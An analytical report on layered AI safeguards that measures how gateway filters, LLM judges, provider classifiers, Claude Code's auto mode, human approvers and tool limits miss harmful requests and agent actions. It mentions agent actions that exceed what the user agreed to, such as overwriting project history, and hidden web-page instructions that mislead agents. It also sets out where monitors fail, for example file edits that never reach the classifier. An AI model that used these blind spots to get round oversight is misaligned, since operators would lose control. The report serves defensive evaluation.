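| Arrangement | Chance of any theft in a year | Average keys stolen | Days until revoked | Average key-days |
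|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty stores, 5% risk each | 87% | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Gateway, 1% risk, theft noticed quickly | 1% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gateway, 1% risk, theft noticed late | 1% | 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
| Gateway, 5% risk, theft noticed late | 5% | 2 | 60 | 120 |

These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how well the company guards the gateway and how quickly it notices a break-in. If it does both well, a gateway is much better than scattered keys. If it guards the gateway no better than an ordinary application and notices late, the average exposure is the same, but all forty keys are stolen at once, and the prompts, rules and logs may be stolen too. The accidental discovery in March is a reason not to assume that companies will notice quickly. Key-days also understate the damage from a fast attack, because a thief can do a lot of harm in one day.

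What an attacker gains also depends on how the gateway stores its keys. PayPal's configuration contains only the names of secrets, and the gateway fetches the secrets from a separate store when it needs them. For its business applications, PayPal uses short-lived credentials that each work for one application. Someone who copies the configuration therefore gets no keys, and a stolen short-lived credential soon expires. An intruder who stays inside the running gateway is harder to stop, because they may be able to request new credentials as the gateway does. But the company can cut off that access in one place, which it could not do if the keys were scattered across hundreds of applications.

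A company with several gateways could go further and let each fetch only the keys for its own applications. If the insurer from the earlier example divided its keys evenly among its chatbot, claims and developer gateways, breaking into one gateway would expose about a third of the keys.

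## Whether anything else catches what the gateway misses

Even when a gateway is working and uncompromised, each of its filters misses some harmful requests. Another filter in the gateway may catch some of these, and the model, its provider or a person may catch others later. How many they catch depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Why filters in one gateway miss the same requests

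Filters in one gateway usually get their text from the same place. In IBM's OneShield, an orchestrator receives each prompt or reply and passes it to every detector, according to DeLuca and colleagues. The detectors run as separate services, so one can crash without stopping the others. But if an orchestrator dropped everything after the tenth page of a document, no detector could find a harmful instruction on page eleven. That truncation would be a common cause in the joint-miss formula.

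The filters may also share a base model. Companies usually make a safety filter by taking an existing language model and training it further on examples of safe and unsafe text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) identifies four public filters: Aegis 2.0, built on Meta's Llama 3; MD-Judge, built on Mistral 7B; ShieldGemma 2, built on Google's Gemma 2; and Meta's own Llama Guard 3. Cloudflare's prompt filter uses Llama Guard 3, so a customer who added Aegis as a second check would have two filters from the Llama family. If Llama handles a rare language badly, both filters probably do too.

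Product names do not always reveal links between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both had answered wrongly. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so filters' mistakes may overlap more as the filters improve.

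Shared training data is another reason filters miss the same requests. OneShield's developers drew on public collections of harmful prompts such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which researchers also use to test other companies' filters. These collections sort harm into categories such as violence, self-harm and fraud, and a filter learns the categories in its examples. A manager's request for an assistant to work out which employees might be pregnant may not trigger any filter trained on these collections.

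Buying from different makers does not remove these causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. It suggests overlapping training text as one explanation. Forecasting probably exaggerates the effect, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Without evidence to the contrary, He and Yu cautiously assume that two AI validators from the same model family may always fail together.

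### How much the misses overlap

Few studies have measured how often AI defences miss the same attacks. When Yang published the test of AI judges in October 2026, a search had found only one earlier study of correlated failures within a stack of AI defences.

Yang converts the overlap into a number of equivalent independent filters:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate)

The average here is the geometric mean of the filters' own miss rates. Two filters with independent misses give *n* = 2. For the two judges with miss rates of 10.5% each and 5.2% together, this gives

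ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

The second judge therefore counted as about a third of an independent filter. Every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and all four judges together scored less than 2. Using a judge from another vendor brought no clear gain among the pairs with complete records. The fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action, scored between 1.8 and 2.1 when paired with a judge.

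A filter's own score could mislead a buyer about what the filter added to the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they made no difference when combined with any group of three judges, because every such group already caught the actions that the extra rules caught.

Yang's results have limits. The actions came from test collections, and nobody adapted them to get past the filters. In one collection, which covered cloud administration and similar work, the standard rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. A filter that misses that many is little help, however independent it is. The tests also showed no link between the rules' misses and the judges', but this doesn't establish that they are independent.

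Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven filters on 647 harmful requests. Four read the text, and three read the target model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Of the 21 possible pairs of filters, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Karne also looked at 344 requests that the model refused in one version and answered in another. With each filter set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the best filter let through 153. The best pair let through 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. At that same false alarm rate, the best single filter let through 116, so most of the pair's advantage came from flagging more requests overall. All seven filters together, held to a total of 1% false alarms, let through 184, more than the best filter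 alone. Retraining one filter on more varied examples helped far more than combining filters. It raised the filter's catch rate on requests that the model answered from 24% to 89%.

Combining classifiers also brought only small gains in a related task, detecting when the kind of traffic reaching a filter has changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the best of three classifiers detected 46 of 49 changes, while the best pair and all three together each detected 48.

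Determined attackers get past many published filters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a stack of six safeguards failed under attack more often than expected from each safeguard's separate results.

None of these studies used a commercial gateway with its customers' real traffic. The evidence so far favours combining filters that work in different ways over adding more AI judges, but a company can't look up how far its own filters overlap.

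### What a proof about perfect filters settles

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that, for certain policies, no computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string of characters, such a filter exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.

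If an algorithm can decide whether any given string violates the policy, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact filter. Given any string, a computer could try prompts until the model produced that string, then see whether the filter blocked it. Since this works for every string, the search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

Every filter for an undecidable policy errs on infinitely many strings. If a filter erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

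A filter can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but it can't always determine whether a program would ever delete customer records. Someone could write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the records only if the calculation finishes. To judge that program, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

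The proof doesn't establish how often a real filter errs, because it counts possible strings, most of which never occur. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks all forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted text as rarely as desired. Such a filter could allow only a list of the permitted texts that make up almost all use. No general method can compile that list for an undecidable policy, but the filter's existence means the proof sets no minimum error rate.

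Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. An exact filter for those strings exists in principle, although perhaps nobody knows how to build it.

Antivirus makers have worked under a similar limit for decades. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, yet companies still find antivirus software worth running. The proof is a good reason to distrust a seller who promises perfect filtering, but a buyer still needs measurements to choose between a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests and one that misses 20%. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state an acceptable error rate, along with the kind of use and the adversary it applies to.

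### The antivirus program on each computer

Many companies with a UTM appliance also ran antivirus software on each computer behind it. That software could scan a file from a USB stick, which never crossed the appliance, or the contents of an encrypted archive after the employee had typed the password. It could also catch viruses that came through an unexpected port, which the appliances in Snyder's tests missed. Some antivirus products also monitored what a program did after it started.

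Most of this benefit came from where the software ran. If the appliance and the computer used the same signatures, both would miss a new virus that no analyst had described, but the computer could still examine files that the appliance could not read. Defences beyond an AI gateway are likewise most useful when they have information that the gateway lacks.

The nearest of these defences is the model's own training, but the model often has no more information than the filters. In Karne's tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B answered only 60 of the 647 harmful requests in their original wording, even with eight tries at each. The model is a weaker backup than this suggests, because the filters were best at catching the requests it would have refused anyway. In the version of the test where the model answered most often, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that the model refused and only 4% of those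 it answered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did much better, catching 63% and 55%.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also found that models and filters fail on some of the same requests. Three models answered 366, 411 and 568 harmful requests, respectively, that two safety monitors both passed.

A company that tests its filter on a standard list of harmful requests can get a high score mostly because the filter catches requests its model would have refused anyway. The company would learn more by sending the list to the model first and scoring the filter only on the requests the model answers.

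### One provider's safeguards

Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use information that a customer's gateway does not have. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. In the first stage, a probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the model's internal activations during every exchange. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. This language model reads the prompt and the reply together, because a reply that looks innocent alone may look different beside the prompt.

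According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these filters cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 86% to 4.4%. In that narrow area, the provider's filters caught most of what the model's training did not. They also wrongly refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and required 23.7% more computing. The new version wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and requires about 1% more computing. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. A single weakness may let many requests through, so this result does not give a miss rate.

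Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the language model caught partly different things, whereas Karne's probes missed the same things as the text filters. This may be because Anthropic trained its probe for a few severe dangers, while Karne trained probes on a general collection of harmful prompts.

A prompt containing 10,000 customers' bank details would pass these filters, because it has nothing to do with weapons.

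Anthropic has also published results for auto mode, a filter on the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those inside its project without a check, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. The classifier's first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, and cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4%. It also clears some by mistake, which raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

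| | Weapons filters | Action filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks |
| Harmless requests or actions stopped | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Running cost | About 1% more computing | A few extra tokens for each checked action |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

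The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read. A hidden instruction on a web page may therefore mislead the agent, but it can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans the pages. The two checks use different evidence, which is a better reason to expect different mistakes than their coming from different vendors would be.

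Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, and its miss rate on a set of invented attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were file edits that never went to the classifier. Anthropic lets such edits through because a programmer can usually undo them, but an edit to a configuration file can change a live system before anyone looks. Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, so buyers need to know which test most resembles their own work.

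### What human reviewers catch

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each risky action. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each person's approval requests. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

These results also show how often people and a filter miss the same commands, which is rarely measured. Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. At their usual rate they would have stopped about 16, so they did especially badly where the filter had failed. If both had checked every command, 110 would still have got through, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the filter alone.

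In the experiment, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But its data from ordinary use suggest the same habit of approving requests, since users approve 97% of them.

People are more careful when they have fewer, larger decisions to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. An insurer could ask staff to approve a new type of payout once, instead of having them click through 300 individual payments. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

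Reviewers who read only what the filter has flagged can correct wrongful blocks but will never find the harmful requests it missed, so they also need to read some of the traffic that passed. If one passed request in 10,000 is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any.

A review queue can also make a filter look better than it is. One of Yang's judges marked 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all 47, but 9.8% if nobody reads the queue and the actions go ahead.

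### Account monitoring and limits on tools

Providers also monitor accounts for patterns across many requests. A filter that misses 20% of harmful requests has only a 0.03% chance of missing five in a row if the misses are independent:

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

If the five requests are so alike that the filter misses all or none of them, the chance is still 20%. Monitoring works best when a person's requests vary, and it usually comes too late to stop the first one. But the provider can close the account, and a record of past behaviour provides evidence that a filter checking one prompt lacks.

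A company gateway can weaken this defence. PayPal's gateway replaces each caller's internal credential with one for the provider, so the provider may see thousands of employees as a few large customers. If an employee misuses a model, PayPal can identify them more easily than the provider can, provided someone examines the gateway's logs.

Providers have trouble checking users' identities even without a gateway. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that identity checks designed for large customers with long computing jobs are harder to apply to huge numbers of small, automated requests. Ansari assessed twenty ways to control models in use and found that major providers already run the basic technology for fifteen. This assessment assumes that the organisation running the model cooperates and that the user is at most moderately skilled.

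Limits on an agent's tools do not depend on judging text, and the November proof is encouraging about them. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, it can block a program's attempt to delete a customer's account, even though no filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever attempt this.

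A tool gateway can apply such limits, but the system that carries out the action can also apply them itself. Suppose a payment system accepts refunds of up to $200 from an AI agent, and no more than 20 a day. The most the agent can wrongly pay out in a day is

20 × $200 = $4,000

even if every filter fails or the request never went through the gateway. The cap cannot tell whether a $150 refund is going to the right customer. It also does not cover harm that an agent causes with permitted actions, such as writing a file that another program later runs.

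Strict limits take work to maintain. Claude Code can run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only what the user allows. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and says that network access breaks the isolation. A company can probably do this work for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for every assistant that summarises documents.

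### Traffic that never reaches the gateway

Direct calls to a model can also come from sources other than a developer with a provider key. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that a background task may still have permission to make them, and advises companies to test for such routes before they rely on the gateway. An employee with a personal account on a phone needs no special permission. In both cases the model's refusals and the provider's filters still apply, but the company's own rules do not.

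Fewer defences apply to a model that runs on an employee's laptop. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its internal parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it without a provider's filter or an account to monitor. Ansari adds that further training can remove the safeguards inside such a model, although controls outside it can remain. A firewall cannot block the requests either, because they never leave the laptop. The company can still restrict which programs employees install and limit what the laptop may do to other systems.

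A gateway that filters text can miss harmful actions that the text doesn't reveal. An agent that operates a web browser from screenshots may send only an instruction to click at a point on the screen, and the filter would need the screenshot to determine whether that point is on "Cancel" or "Delete all". An agent may also write a script that runs every night. The script makes no model calls when it runs, so the gateway has nothing to inspect even if the script starts deleting the wrong files.

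The other defences cover these gaps unevenly:

| What happens | Model's refusals | Provider's filters | Limits in the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway's filters miss a request | May miss it too | Apply to the dangers they cover | Apply |
| An application calls the model directly | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| An employee runs a model on a laptop | Apply unless someone has removed them | Absent | Apply to other systems |
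| An agent clicks on a screen | Depend on what the model recognises | Depend on whether they read images | Apply |
| A finished script runs | Absent | Absent | Apply |

Limits in the tools cover the most cases because they control the action itself, whatever led to it. They don't stop an employee from pasting confidential text into a personal account, since no company tool is involved. Refusals and provider filters don't help either, because they are meant to catch dangerous requests, and a customer list isn't one. The company would need data-loss prevention on the employee's computer, which can check the text before it leaves the browser. This is the closest counterpart to the antivirus program behind a UTM appliance, and it works only on computers that the company manages.
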